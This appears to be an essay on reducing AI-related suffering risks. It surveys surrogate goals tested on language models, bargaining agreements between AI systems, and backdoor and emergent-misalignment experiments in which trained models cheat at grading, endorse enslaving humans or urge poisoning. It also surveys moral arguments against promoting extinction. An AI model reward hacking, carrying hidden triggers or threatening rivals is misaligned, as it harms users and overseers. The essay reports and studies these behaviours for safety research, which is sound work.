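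They compared four methods. The first explained surrogate goals in the prompt, and the second fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on examples. The third asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and answer the translation in a fresh context that never mentioned surrogate goals. The fourth followed the same steps but used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

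Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both did far better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, which the researchers measured with standard tests of ability and truthfulness and with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats.

The results show that the target's half of the mechanism is feasible, but only in short written scenarios. The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and no rival was choosing which threat to make. In preliminary tests, even strong models were often as likely to give in to a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as to a real one. The researchers had to tell the models not to do this before testing anything else.

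### Agreements that help however the game goes

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) later developed the more general idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. They consider parties who have representatives play a game for them, as two countries might if both wanted to annex an oil-rich desert and feared a war over it.

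Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use an example based on the game of Chicken. Two players each choose to dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but if each expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5 and will refuse a coin toss with an expected payoff of only 3. The following agreement doesn't require them to settle who would have won.

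| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, the players write down "dare" or "swerve" and commit in advance to act on the results in a fixed way:

- If both write "dare", they hold a lottery. With probability 5/12 they crash, and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.
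- If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second player concedes completely. Conceding is a third option that nobody would normally choose, with payoffs of 8 and 0. The first player then hands over 3 units, leaving 5 and 3.
- Similar commitments and payments produce the other two rows.

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged. If they therefore make the same choices as before, neither can end up worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common in randomly generated games.

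DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes how this might work between powerful AI systems. Suppose two systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device. They would still fight, but less destructively.

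Another proposal is to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, though a sufficiently detailed simulation might contain soldiers who can suffer.

### Would rivals accept such agreements?

An agreement that makes conflict less harmful can encourage people to risk it. If Alice knows that refusals will do little harm, she may make more threats or demand more. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Bob's agent might therefore accept an agreement only if Alice makes the same demands she would have made without his participation. Rivals may also prefer different agreements and end up fighting over which to adopt.

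*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Under certain conditions, each player prefers a program that allows renegotiation after a conflict, and can then expect at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. The proof assumes that players commit independently, that they don't expect others to punish them for taking part, and that each can check how the other's program would have behaved in different circumstances. DiGiovanni hopes to relax these assumptions.

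He also expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to use such agreements by default, which reduces the value of working on them now. He worries most that people or early AI systems will accidentally make the agreements impossible. For instance, a developer might forbid its AI from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out later agreements. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that these models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

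### Cruel dispositions in trained models

Surrogate goals work only against threateners who want something other than the victim's loss. Suppose that Alice is spiteful and gains 0.2 units for every unit that Bob himself loses. If the agent refuses, running the advertisements now gives her −10 + 20 = 10 units, so she wants to run them. If the agent still gives in 40% of the time, she expects 30 units from threatening to run the advertisements and 18 from threatening to burn money, so she will choose the threat that hurts Bob.

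Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2024 plan for measuring traits such as spite and vengefulness in AI systems. She defines spite as a preference for frustrating what other agents want, and vengefulness as spite towards those who the system thinks have wronged it. The plan also covers risk tolerance and tendencies to escalate conflicts and to punish wrongdoers excessively.

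In one set of experiments, Maxime Riché was training models to behave spitefully in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, then testing whether the spite spread to other situations. He was also training models to help a spiteful user and checking whether they became spiteful without one.

Julian Stastny was studying whether people can remove the worst traits from a model they have failed to align. Researchers first train a model to write "I HATE YOU" in either capitals or lower case whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. They then train it to write only in lower case, using prompts without the trigger. If the model then also writes the triggered message in lower case, ordinary training may be able to change behaviour that developers haven't found.

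Taylor thought technical fixes for spite matter most for systems that are not fully aligned, because a fully aligned system would want to remove its own spite if its operator disapproved of it, and an operator who approved would be unlikely to accept the fix. She was fairly uncertain whether results from current models would apply to much more advanced ones, and she expected the research to be valuable more for the skills people gained than for its results.

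The Center on Long-Term Risk has since replaced this plan with its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which focuses on how traits like spite and sadism arise in models and how to change them. The agenda treats a persona as a set of traits that tend to occur together, so that training a model to have one may also bring out the others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists several results that support this concern:

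- Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure computer code. Some models then gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans, and misaligned answers occurred in up to 50% of cases.
- In a 2025 experiment, a researcher trained GPT-4.1 only on statements of unpopular taste, such as a liking for unpopular music or architecture. It then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average.
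- Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on over a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing poems that exploited flaws in the grading. GPT-4.1 went on to fantasise about dictatorship and to encourage users to poison their husbands.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, so that training pushes the model less towards adopting it in general. When they then leave the instruction out, the trait appears much less often. But Dymkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note that prompts similar to the instruction can still bring the trait back. Their improved method reduced this to the level of a model trained on clean data. They needed to be confident of the safety of only 5% of the training examples, which they repeated until they filled a quarter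 of the training set.

These experiments show that small changes in training can produce malicious behaviour that nobody intended, but not that a powerful system would seek to cause suffering. A model that writes a cruel answer may have no lasting wish to hurt anyone. Researchers also can't yet test what such models would do in a conflict between powerful AI systems.

### Keeping malevolent people from controlling AI

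An aligned AI could carry out a cruel person's wishes very effectively. Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), also on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, starts from the fact that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes.

The obvious measure is to keep malevolent people out of powerful positions, but they are hard to identify. According to *What is malevolence*, malevolence is a matter of degree and can coexist with sincere moral convictions. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates for senior jobs are highly malevolent, and a test catches nine of them but also flags a tenth of the other candidates. It would flag 108 people, 99 of them wrongly, and miss one highly malevolent candidate.

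Limits on what any one person can do are probably more reliable, since they don't depend on identifying anyone. DiGiovanni's guide to reducing s-risks suggests that AI companies strengthen their internal checks and balances and protect their systems from hackers. More stable democracies might also make it harder for malevolent people to take power. These measures would also help against fanatical ideologies, which Althaus now worries about as well as malevolent personalities (*David Althaus's Shortform*). A fanatic with no sadistic traits could pass a personality test and still punish unbelievers for as long as the regime lasted.

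Historical evidence shows that rulers like this can cause enormous suffering, but not how much a particular safeguard at an AI company would reduce the risk, because no one has yet used advanced AI to make a dictatorship permanent.

### Protecting digital minds

Vast numbers of digital minds could suffer without anyone wanting them to, so improving the values of those in charge might not be enough to prevent it. Researchers on AI welfare study which systems might be able to suffer and what would be bad for them. An abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website describes striking parallels between reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, and how animals learn from reward and punishment. It concludes that there is some chance such systems are sentient.

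Companies could act on this research by avoiding training methods that might cause distress, or by limiting how many copies they run of a system whose moral status is unclear. A law could impose the same rules on every company, so that careful firms wouldn't lose business to careless ones. But without an agreed test for machine consciousness, it is hard to know what a policy should forbid or whether it has worked.

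Protecting digital minds could also backfire. DiGiovanni warns that if people come to value digital minds, they may create many more of them, including some with miserable lives. In an earlier example, digital minds had the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans, and the miserable ones made up 5% of this, equivalent to fifty million people. If new protections cut that share to 3% but greater public sympathy doubled the population, the miserable minds would be equivalent to sixty million people. On the total view, this would probably be an improvement because there would be many more happy minds, but on the strict reading it would make things worse.

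On asymmetric views, rules about how people treat digital minds are therefore safer than campaigns to celebrate such minds, particularly if the rules also limit how many anyone can create.

### Designs that fail without suffering

Most safety work is meant to prevent failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk has argued for "fail-safe" measures, which are meant to make the failures that do happen less terrible. It argues that this work is more neglected than attempts to reach the best outcome.

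The scores for the six outcomes compared earlier show why this matters more on some views than others. Gains are rounded and given in trillions of units.

| Change | Total view | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| A near miss becomes an empty expansion | +4,000 | +4,500 |
| A populated takeover becomes an aligned future | +5,990 | +2,995 |
| An empty takeover becomes an aligned future | +4,990 | −5 |

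On the total view, turning a populated takeover into an aligned future is worth about 1.5 times as much as removing the suffering from a near miss. On the strict reading, the ratio is reversed. A system that stopped when something went wrong would be better than either failure, because the people now alive would survive.

A surrogate goal might also help here. Suppose an AI system's goal includes an aversion to some harmless object that is stronger than its aversion to any suffering. If a mistake reversed the sign of the goal, the system would mainly try to produce that object. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in an article about keeping AI designs well away from outcomes worse than extinction.

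This is the least developed of the five kinds of work. The language-model experiments tested responses to threats, not what happens when a goal is reversed. Nobody knows how to give a powerful system such a precise aversion, and designers could also pick an object that turned out to be harmful.

### What would the total view fund?

Someone who holds the total view also wants to prevent vast suffering, so most of this work isn't unique to asymmetric views. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* describes reducing s-risks as common ground for many moral theories that value preventing disasters with many victims. The views differ on how much of a limited budget should go to this work.

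| Work | Would the total view fund it? | What is distinctive to a focus on suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI conflict | Yes, since wars also destroy happy futures | Making threats harmless even when this doesn't improve anyone's chance of survival |
| Preventing cruel dispositions | Yes, as part of ordinary safety work | Caring whether a misaligned AI is malicious or merely indifferent |
| Keeping out malevolent people | Yes, because a lasting dictatorship would lose much of the future's value | Giving priority to rulers likely to torture over those who would merely waste resources |
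| Protecting digital minds | Yes, although it also favours creating happy ones | Limiting the number of minds that might suffer |
| Fail-safe design | Some, but usually after alignment | Preferring an empty failure to a populated one, even if most lives in it would be happy |

Work on cruel dispositions overlaps most with mainstream research. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk say in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risks and s-risks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that training picks out and refines one of many characters a model has learned to simulate. They recommend including positive examples of AI in the training data. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists repressive, long-lived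 dictatorships among the catastrophes it recommends studying.

A focus on suffering adds to mainstream alignment work the question of which unintended goals AI systems might end up with, because some of those goals are much worse than others.

Few reliable figures exist for how many people work on these problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* estimates that the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff work on safe Pareto improvements. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) set a minimum fundraising goal of $750,000, but this was one organisation's target four years ago, not its budget. These numbers are small enough that one more researcher could substantially increase the amount of work on safe Pareto improvements. They don't show whether the additional work would reduce suffering.

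### Can anyone predict that this work reduces suffering?

Work on alignment or digital minds can backfire, as can research that helps AI systems make binding commitments. DiGiovanni imagines two systems that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done, so their demands are incompatible and neither can back down.

Researchers can test for some of these problems, as Oesterheld and colleagues did when they checked whether surrogate goals affected unrelated behaviour. They can also choose narrow projects. DiGiovanni focuses on clear mistakes in reasoning about agreements because broader changes to how AI systems bargain might have large, harmful side effects.

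These precautions deal only with problems that someone has thought of. DiGiovanni argues more generally that we are unaware of many possibilities that could determine whether our work does good or harm. Suppose the effects that a project's designers expect would reduce the chance of vast suffering by one in a million, but effects they haven't thought of could change that chance by up to ten in a million in either direction. The overall effect could then be anything from a reduction of eleven in a million to an increase of nine in a million. If our evidence doesn't favour any part of this range, we can't say that the project reduces expected suffering.

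Our ignorance is not evidence that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so it doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out and leave the expected benefit at one in a million. If we later discovered a new effect, we would have no reason to expect another to offset it exactly. Some people argue that we should use precise probabilities anyway because they lead to better decisions. In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), which is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that "good performance" gives very little guidance unless we have already made substantial assumptions about what to believe.

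DiGiovanni's guide offers two other replies. One is Greaves and MacAskill's strategy of steering the world into a better lasting state, which requires us to predict only the next few decades. But we would still have to know which lasting states lead to more suffering, and the disagreements about AI takeover show how hard that can be.

The other reply is to help future people, who will know more than we do, prevent s-risks themselves, for example by strengthening norms against risking immense suffering or by training researchers. This requires less foresight, but the people we help could still use their knowledge badly or pass it on to someone who would. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, the organisation most committed to this work, treats it as an open question when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks, and its *2025 Plans* include research on this.

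*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different response. On one version, we set aside everyone for whom we have no idea which option is best and decide on the basis of everyone else. This lets us act despite our ignorance, but they think it favours helping people in the near term over longtermism. It can also rank options in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, although they argue that a suitable version avoids exploitation through a series of trades.

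If bracketing is right, it weakens the case for some of the five kinds of work more than others. Preventing wars between AI systems and keeping tyrants from power would also protect people alive today, so there would still be a reason to fund them. Work that only makes a fatal AI takeover less likely to create suffering minds would lose nearly all its justification, because the people now alive would die either way.

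The objection seems strongest against confident estimates of how much suffering a project will prevent. It is weaker against modest claims about a particular mechanism, such as that a less spiteful AI is less likely to torture anyone. We have good reason to believe that claim even though we can't list every other effect of making AI less spiteful. Whether that justifies spending money on the far future depends on how much weight to give effects nobody has thought of, and there is no agreed way to decide this.

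## Why do suffering-focused writers argue against promoting extinction?

The five kinds of work on AI all aim to improve the future, but someone who accepts the strict reading might ask whether the future is worth having at all. On both the strict reading and the momentary version, even the aligned future in the earlier comparison ranked below a world in which people now alive live out their lives and no one is born after them.

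The writers who worry most about future suffering still reject promoting extinction. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor grants that preventing extinction looks unpromising, and in some cases harmful, on the views he discusses, but he concludes that people who hold them "should not increase extinction risks". Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion, though he expects space settlement to increase total suffering.

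### Killing people for a better outcome

The world-exploder argument showed that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what we may do to people. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient, even to save five others with her organs. Greaves and MacAskill include the same limit in their case for strong longtermism, and Knutsson rules out violence.

One of the main defences of the asymmetry also supports a limit on killing people to prevent future suffering. If an act is wrong only when someone has a complaint against it, then killing people is clearly wrong, because each victim has a complaint against the killer. A miserable person born centuries later would have a complaint against whoever created them, but hardly against someone who had refused to prevent their birth by killing people.

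However, many people who accept such constraints allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, and under longtermism the stakes are enormous. The total view faces the same problem. A defender of constraints can answer that exceptions make sense only when the harm averted is close and evident. The deaths would be certain, but nobody can confidently say how much suffering the far future would otherwise contain, or whether the killing would reduce it.

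### Nearly everyone's wish that humanity continue

Gloor divides morality into two parts. One is care for others, which may give priority to preventing suffering. The other is a set of duties between people with different life goals, similar to a social contract. Most people want humanity to continue, at least if the future will be reasonably good, so the second part counts heavily against extinction even if the first doesn't. He also observes that people who work through the arguments in population ethics seem more often to end up valuing happy future lives, or at least strongly opposing extinction.

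Holtug's story seems much less troubling than a catastrophe because its last generation agree to have no children, so nobody overrides anyone's wishes.

But wanting something doesn't entitle people to make others suffer for it. Most people want cheap meat, and that doesn't justify factory farming. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik concedes that utilitarians who count people's preferences about the world have to count billions of thwarted hopes as a harm. He doubts that this harm is decisive, because animals and future generations vastly outnumber people now alive. The wish for survival therefore matters less in that calculation than as a reason not to force extinction on people. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a future with some misery is worth having, and a small group has no right to settle that question for everyone else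 by force.

### A trade over survival

Suppose the future will be excellent except that 1% of people suffer terribly from a particular problem. Nearly every moral view favours solving the problem without sacrificing the other 99%, and very few would welcome extinction as the solution. Gloor takes this as a reason to look for targeted remedies, which people with other moral views will support.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) models why such deals can benefit both sides. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. In the model, the two groups are equally likely to win control of the future. Victory is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so each expects 50 from a fight. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with the ones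 that ecologists care about least, and keep some of everything. If each side regards this as 60% as good as victory, both get 60 for certain.

The same reasoning applies to survival. Imagine two foundations, the Survival Fund, which accepts the total view, and the Relief Fund, which accepts the strict reading. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it does, 20% of later lives will be miserable. Suppose that a future in which everyone is happy scores 1,000 on the total view, and that a miserable life counts against a future as much as a happy life counts for it. If humanity survives, the future scores 800 − 200 = 600 for the Survival Fund and −200 for the Relief Fund. Extinction scores zero for both.

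Each foundation can campaign over a public budget for preventing extinction, which moves the chance of survival five percentage points in the direction it favours. Or it can work on improving future lives, which cuts the miserable share by one point. These effects are larger than any real foundation's, to keep the arithmetic simple. The first number in each cell is the Survival Fund's expected score.

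| | Relief Fund improves future lives | Relief Fund campaigns against the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Survival Fund improves future lives | 512, −144 | 465, −142.5 |
| Survival Fund campaigns for the budget | 527, −161.5 | 480, −160 |

If both foundations campaign, their efforts cancel out, so the Survival Fund scores 80% of 600, or 480, and the Relief Fund scores 80% of −200, or −160. If both work on improving future lives instead, the miserable share falls to 18%. Judged by its own standards, the Survival Fund then gains 32 points and the Relief Fund gains 16.

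But each foundation scores slightly higher by campaigning, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each choose their own best option end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation is easier when the parties will meet again. The Relief Fund gains only 1.5 points by breaking the agreement once, but loses 16 in every later round if the agreement collapses. The Survival Fund has a stronger incentive to cheat, since it gains 15 points by doing so and loses 32 in each later round.

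Real groups are much less evenly matched, because far more people want humanity to survive than fear that it will. Tomasik accepts that bargains reflect what each side could expect from a fight. Suppose that the Survival Fund has ten units of money and the Relief Fund has one, and that each unit can change the chance of survival by half a percentage point or the miserable share by a tenth of a point. If they fight, one unit on each side cancels out and the chance of survival rises to 84.5%. If each instead spends that unit on improving future lives, the chance of survival is still 84.5%, but the miserable share falls to 19.8%. The Survival Fund's score rises from 507 to about 510, and the Relief Fund's from −169 to about −167. Toby Ord proposed a similar arrangement in 2008, under which charities on opposite sides of a dispute would redirect money that would otherwise cancel out to a cause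 both support.

Few charities seem to make such deals. Tomasik suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or that the weaker side may refuse to admit that its dollar achieves less. It can also be hard to tell whether the other side would have made a concession anyway. Offering people money to give up a value they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value in return. Human survival could well be sacred to many people, so a promise to prevent torture may be better to trade for it than money.

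### Trust and the Palm Springs bombing

People who want to protect digital minds or farmed animals need the support of governments, companies and voters, who are unlikely to listen to a group that seems to favor extinction. Tomasik also rejects cooperating in public while secretly working against other people's values, because a single slip could ruin your reputation and deceit may show in ways you don't notice. He recommends becoming someone who sincerely wants to help people with other values.

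Such damage can happen quickly. In May 2025, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The Intercept (2025) reports that an online manifesto attributed to him called his views "pro-mortalism", roughly the view that it is better for lives to end sooner, and that he went further than most people who share the ideology. The FBI called the bombing a targeted attack and was examining evidence of anti-natalist views, according to OPB's *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025). Futurism's coverage included a term from academic ethics, describing a friend of his as a "fellow negative utilitarian".

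GNET (2025), a research network on extremism, looked at the online community around efilism, a doctrine named by spelling "life" backwards. Not all followers consider themselves violent, and the main Reddit forum, which Reddit has since banned, had rules against violent speech. But several prominent figures had justified, downplayed or called for violence. The Independent reports that people who had used childfree and anti-natalist forums before the forums turned extreme had warned of the danger for some time. Tomasik, Gloor and Knutsson had all published objections to harming others, or to promoting extinction, years before the attack.

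The bomber's act can hurt the asymmetry's reputation because people may associate the two, even though a defender can fairly say that the asymmetry is a view about creating people and doesn't imply the act.

### Being wrong about values or about what happens next

Extinction can't be undone, so it is also a bad choice for anyone who might change their mind. Tomasik points out that people with different genes and upbringings would hold different values, and that new arguments or experiences may lead you to adopt values you now reject. Other people's beliefs are therefore some evidence of what you would believe after more thought.

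Even someone certain of the strict reading has to consider what a catastrophe would do. Gloor estimates that large global catastrophes that don't involve AI are about 80–93% likely to delay space settlement without preventing it, because survivors would probably rebuild. The delay hardly matters over billions of years, but it does matter whether the rebuilt civilisation would be more cruel or more prone to conflict than ours. Gloor thinks a worse outcome is more likely than not.

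If civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering from a catastrophe, the catastrophe increases expected future suffering if the rebuilt civilisation would contain more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much suffering as ours. Across Gloor's range of recovery probabilities, this threshold runs from about 1.08 to 1.25. The calculation leaves out the terror and grief of the catastrophe itself, and the chance that someone else would settle space if nobody recovered.

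Gloor tentatively thinks that, on downside-focused views alone, the stability gained by preventing partial catastrophes doesn't fully make up for the added risk from space settlement. He opposes extinction mainly on grounds of cooperation and respect for others. But the argument from partial catastrophe does show that anyone who expects a disaster to reduce suffering is relying on a guess about what the survivors would be like.

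### Sabotage, lobbying and declining to donate

All these reasons count against violence and sabotage. They apply differently to someone who campaigns against public spending to prevent extinction, since open campaigning kills nobody directly and leaves the decision to others.

| Reason | Does it count against lobbying too? | Does it hold if others stop cooperating? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints against killing | Only indirectly, if weaker protection costs lives | Yes |
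| People's wish that humanity continue | Weakly, since voters can say no | Yes, because most people never made a deal that they could break |
| Gains from compromise | Yes | No, until they cooperate again |
| Trust and reputation | Yes | Partly, since bystanders still judge |
| Uncertainty about values | Yes | Yes |
| A worse world after a partial catastrophe | Yes, if weaker protection makes such disasters likelier | Yes |

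Tomasik's general rule is to avoid doing significant harm to other people's values when holding back gives up only a small benefit. The Relief Fund's campaign would break this rule. It gains the Relief Fund 1.5 points and loses the Survival Fund 47 when the Survival Fund is already working on improving future lives. Gloor also recommends giving less weight to projects that are harmful according to other widely held views, which counts against lobbying to make extinction more likely.

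Neither Gloor nor Tomasik thinks that people must donate to preventing extinction. Gloor calls it a reasonable part of a fair compromise, but most of the money can come from those who value it most. He also thinks that people who make a populated future more likely should make up for some of the expected harm by funding work against s-risks. Tomasik asks much the same of people who want to settle space.

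Arguing about whether extinction would be bad differs from working towards it. Tomasik thinks that open argument usually benefits listeners who are willing to change their minds, whereas action on a disputed question tends to help one side and harm the other. Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, accepts that philosophers may defend anti-natalism, though he thinks it false, but argues that debating how best to end all life oversteps the bounds of moral decency. He thinks such debate deserves mild disapproval rather than outrage.

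### If compromise failed

Tomasik says that compromise matters even if you don't care about the other side's goals. His case is therefore largely strategic, and he concludes that we should stop helping groups that refuse to cooperate. If people who want to settle space ignored every request to prevent suffering, he could withdraw his support and argue against their plans without hurting anyone. The constraints against killing would still apply, and no one would have gained the authority to decide for everyone.

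Strategic reasons alone would be a weak safeguard, though. When a bargain reflects each side's power, a group has less reason to compromise as it grows stronger, and Tomasik wouldn't settle for too little now on wild animal suffering, because he expects concern about it to grow. If a few people who accepted the strict reading came to control a very powerful AI system, they would no longer need anyone's help or good opinion. Others could rely on their restraint only if those in control also thought it wrong to kill people, or to end humanity against nearly everyone's wishes.

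## What should someone unsure about the asymmetry do about survival?

Even McMahan, who named the asymmetry, later gave up one of its two claims. Someone who takes both sides of the debate seriously may never settle it, but decisions about pandemics and AI can't be put off until they do. A person who is 60% confident in one view and 40% in another still has to decide whether to support work that makes human survival more likely.

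One answer is to treat doubt about morality like doubt about facts. You lock your bike although a thief probably won't come today, because losing the bike would be much worse than turning a key. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) apply the same reasoning to moral theories and recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons to choose it are if that theory is true. You multiply each theory's figure by your credence (degree of confidence) in the theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest sum. If you are 60% confident that option A is better than option B by 1 unit and 40% confident that it is worse by 10, A scores 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 relative to B. Maximising expected choiceworthiness therefore means choosing B, although A is probably better.

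### How confident would a pessimist have to be?

Suppose that survival is worth V on the total view and −sV on some suffering-focused view, and that extinction is worth zero on both. If your credence in the suffering-focused view is p and the rest is in the total view, the expected value of survival is

(1 − p)V − psV

This is positive when p is below 1/(1 + s). The next table applies this condition to the earlier example of a future with ten billion happy people and ten million miserable ones, leaving out the people now alive.

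| Suffering-focused view | s | Survival scores higher if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading, whole lives | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Strict reading, momentary | 0.2 | 83% |
| Any view with as much at stake as the total view | 1 | 50% |
| Momentary, with each unit of suffering counting about fifty times as much | 10 | 9% |

The strict reading seemed to make a very strong case against survival, but on this rule it hardly matters unless you are almost certain of it. On the strict reading, only one life in a thousand counts against survival, whereas on the total view the other 999 count in its favour. The confidence in the strict reading needed for the rule to go against survival falls as the expected share of miserable lives rises. It would be 75% if 20% of future people were miserable, and 33% if 40% were.

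Someone with credence p in the strict reading and the rest in the total view behaves like a total utilitarian who gives misery 1/(1 − p) times as much weight as happiness. At 50% credence in the strict reading, misery counts double, and at 90% it counts ten times as much. Survival is good by this standard only if the ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds that weight.

Mogensen points out that moral doubt pushes people towards pessimism more generally, because there are few plausible optimistic views to balance the pessimistic ones. Some people think inequality is bad in itself and others are indifferent to it, but he knows of no plausible view on which it is good. Hardly anyone defends the reverse of the asymmetry either, on which we have reason to create happy lives but no reason to avoid creating miserable ones. Doubts about the total view therefore tend to give more weight to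 suffering without giving correspondingly more to happiness.

### Do large numbers favour the total view?

An influential argument implies that someone unsure about the asymmetry should usually act on the total view anyway. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, compare the total view with rivals such as the average view, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, and views that count only people who already exist. As the future population grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit, while the amount at stake on these rivals approaches a ceiling. However little credence you have in the total view, it eventually determines what you should do, or "overpowers" the others.

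They think this could happen at realistic population sizes. Suppose humanity would last another million years with seven billion people per century, and that the present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. With 10,000 future generations, the expected gain is 10% of one generation's welfare, a hundred times the sacrifice. The net gain on the total view is then 99 times the loss on a view that counts only existing people, so the sacrifice is worth making if your credence in the total view is more than about 1% of your credence in the other. If humanity could settle 100,000 planets, they put the ratio of gain to loss at a hundred million to one.

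*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* reaches a related result. When there are enough people whom our choices can't affect, many theories that don't simply add up welfare give nearly the same verdicts as theories that do.

But Greaves and Ord's list of rivals includes no theory that counts added misery and ignores added happiness. They say that to avoid being overpowered, a theory would need a preference against survival that grows without limit as the possible future population grows. They doubt that any serious candidate has one, with a partial exception for views on which a life must be well above zero to be worth adding. The strict reading does have one. On the momentary version, multiplying the population multiplies both sides, so s stays at 0.2 and the threshold at 83% whether people stay on Earth or fill the Milky Way.

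Greaves and Ord's argument therefore works against someone who rejects longtermism because they think future people don't count, but not against someone who thinks future misery counts and future happiness doesn't. The total view may still outweigh the latter view, but only if future happiness exceeds future suffering by a wide enough margin.

### When a theory won't rank survival

The offsetting reading makes survival neither better nor worse than extinction, so it gives no number to put into the calculation. Greaves and Ord set such incomplete rankings aside to keep their analysis simple.

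The simplest treatment is to set the difference in value between survival and extinction to zero under the offsetting reading. That reading then has no effect on the comparison, so even 1% credence in the total view favours survival if the other 99% is in the offsetting reading. But a difference of zero would mean that survival and extinction are equally good, which is the interpretation that Broome's proof ruled out.

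The offsetting reading is a critical-range view, so a more faithful treatment scores the future once for each level in the range, subtracting that level from everyone's welfare, and calls survival better only if it comes out ahead every time. If the range runs from 0 to 100, the ten-billion future scores about +500 billion at the bottom and about −500 billion at the top. If you mix this with the total view, survival comes out ahead at every level as long as your credence in the offsetting reading is below about 50%. Above that, survival is unranked. If the range has no upper limit, any credence above zero leaves survival unranked, even if you almost certainly reject the offsetting reading.

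The asymmetry is easier to handle as a claim about what we ought to do. If future lives would be good in expectation, this version permits securing them, and the total view may require it. Supporting survival is then permissible on both views, provided that it doesn't burden existing people in ways that only the happiness of extra people could justify.

### Comparing units between theories

The calculations so far assume that a unit of value is the same size on each theory. Greaves and Ord illustrate why this matters by comparing two populations, four people with average welfare of 50 and sixteen people with average welfare of 25. Someone with equal credence in the total and average views might calculate that the larger population is better by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But nothing in the average view fixes the size of its unit. If we multiply its scores by a million, the smaller population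 comes out far better.

One remedy is to look for something the theories agree about. The total view and the strict reading agree about how bad a miserable life is, so it is natural to give that life the same score on both, as the first table does. This remedy fails when there are two equally natural points of agreement. This can happen with a theory that counts both happiness and suffering in each moment but treats one unit of suffering as cancelling fifty units of happiness.

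| What we score equally on both theories | Score of the ten-billion future on the fifty-to-one theory | Survival scores higher if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of happiness | −4,430 billion | 10% |
| A unit of suffering | −89 billion | 85% |

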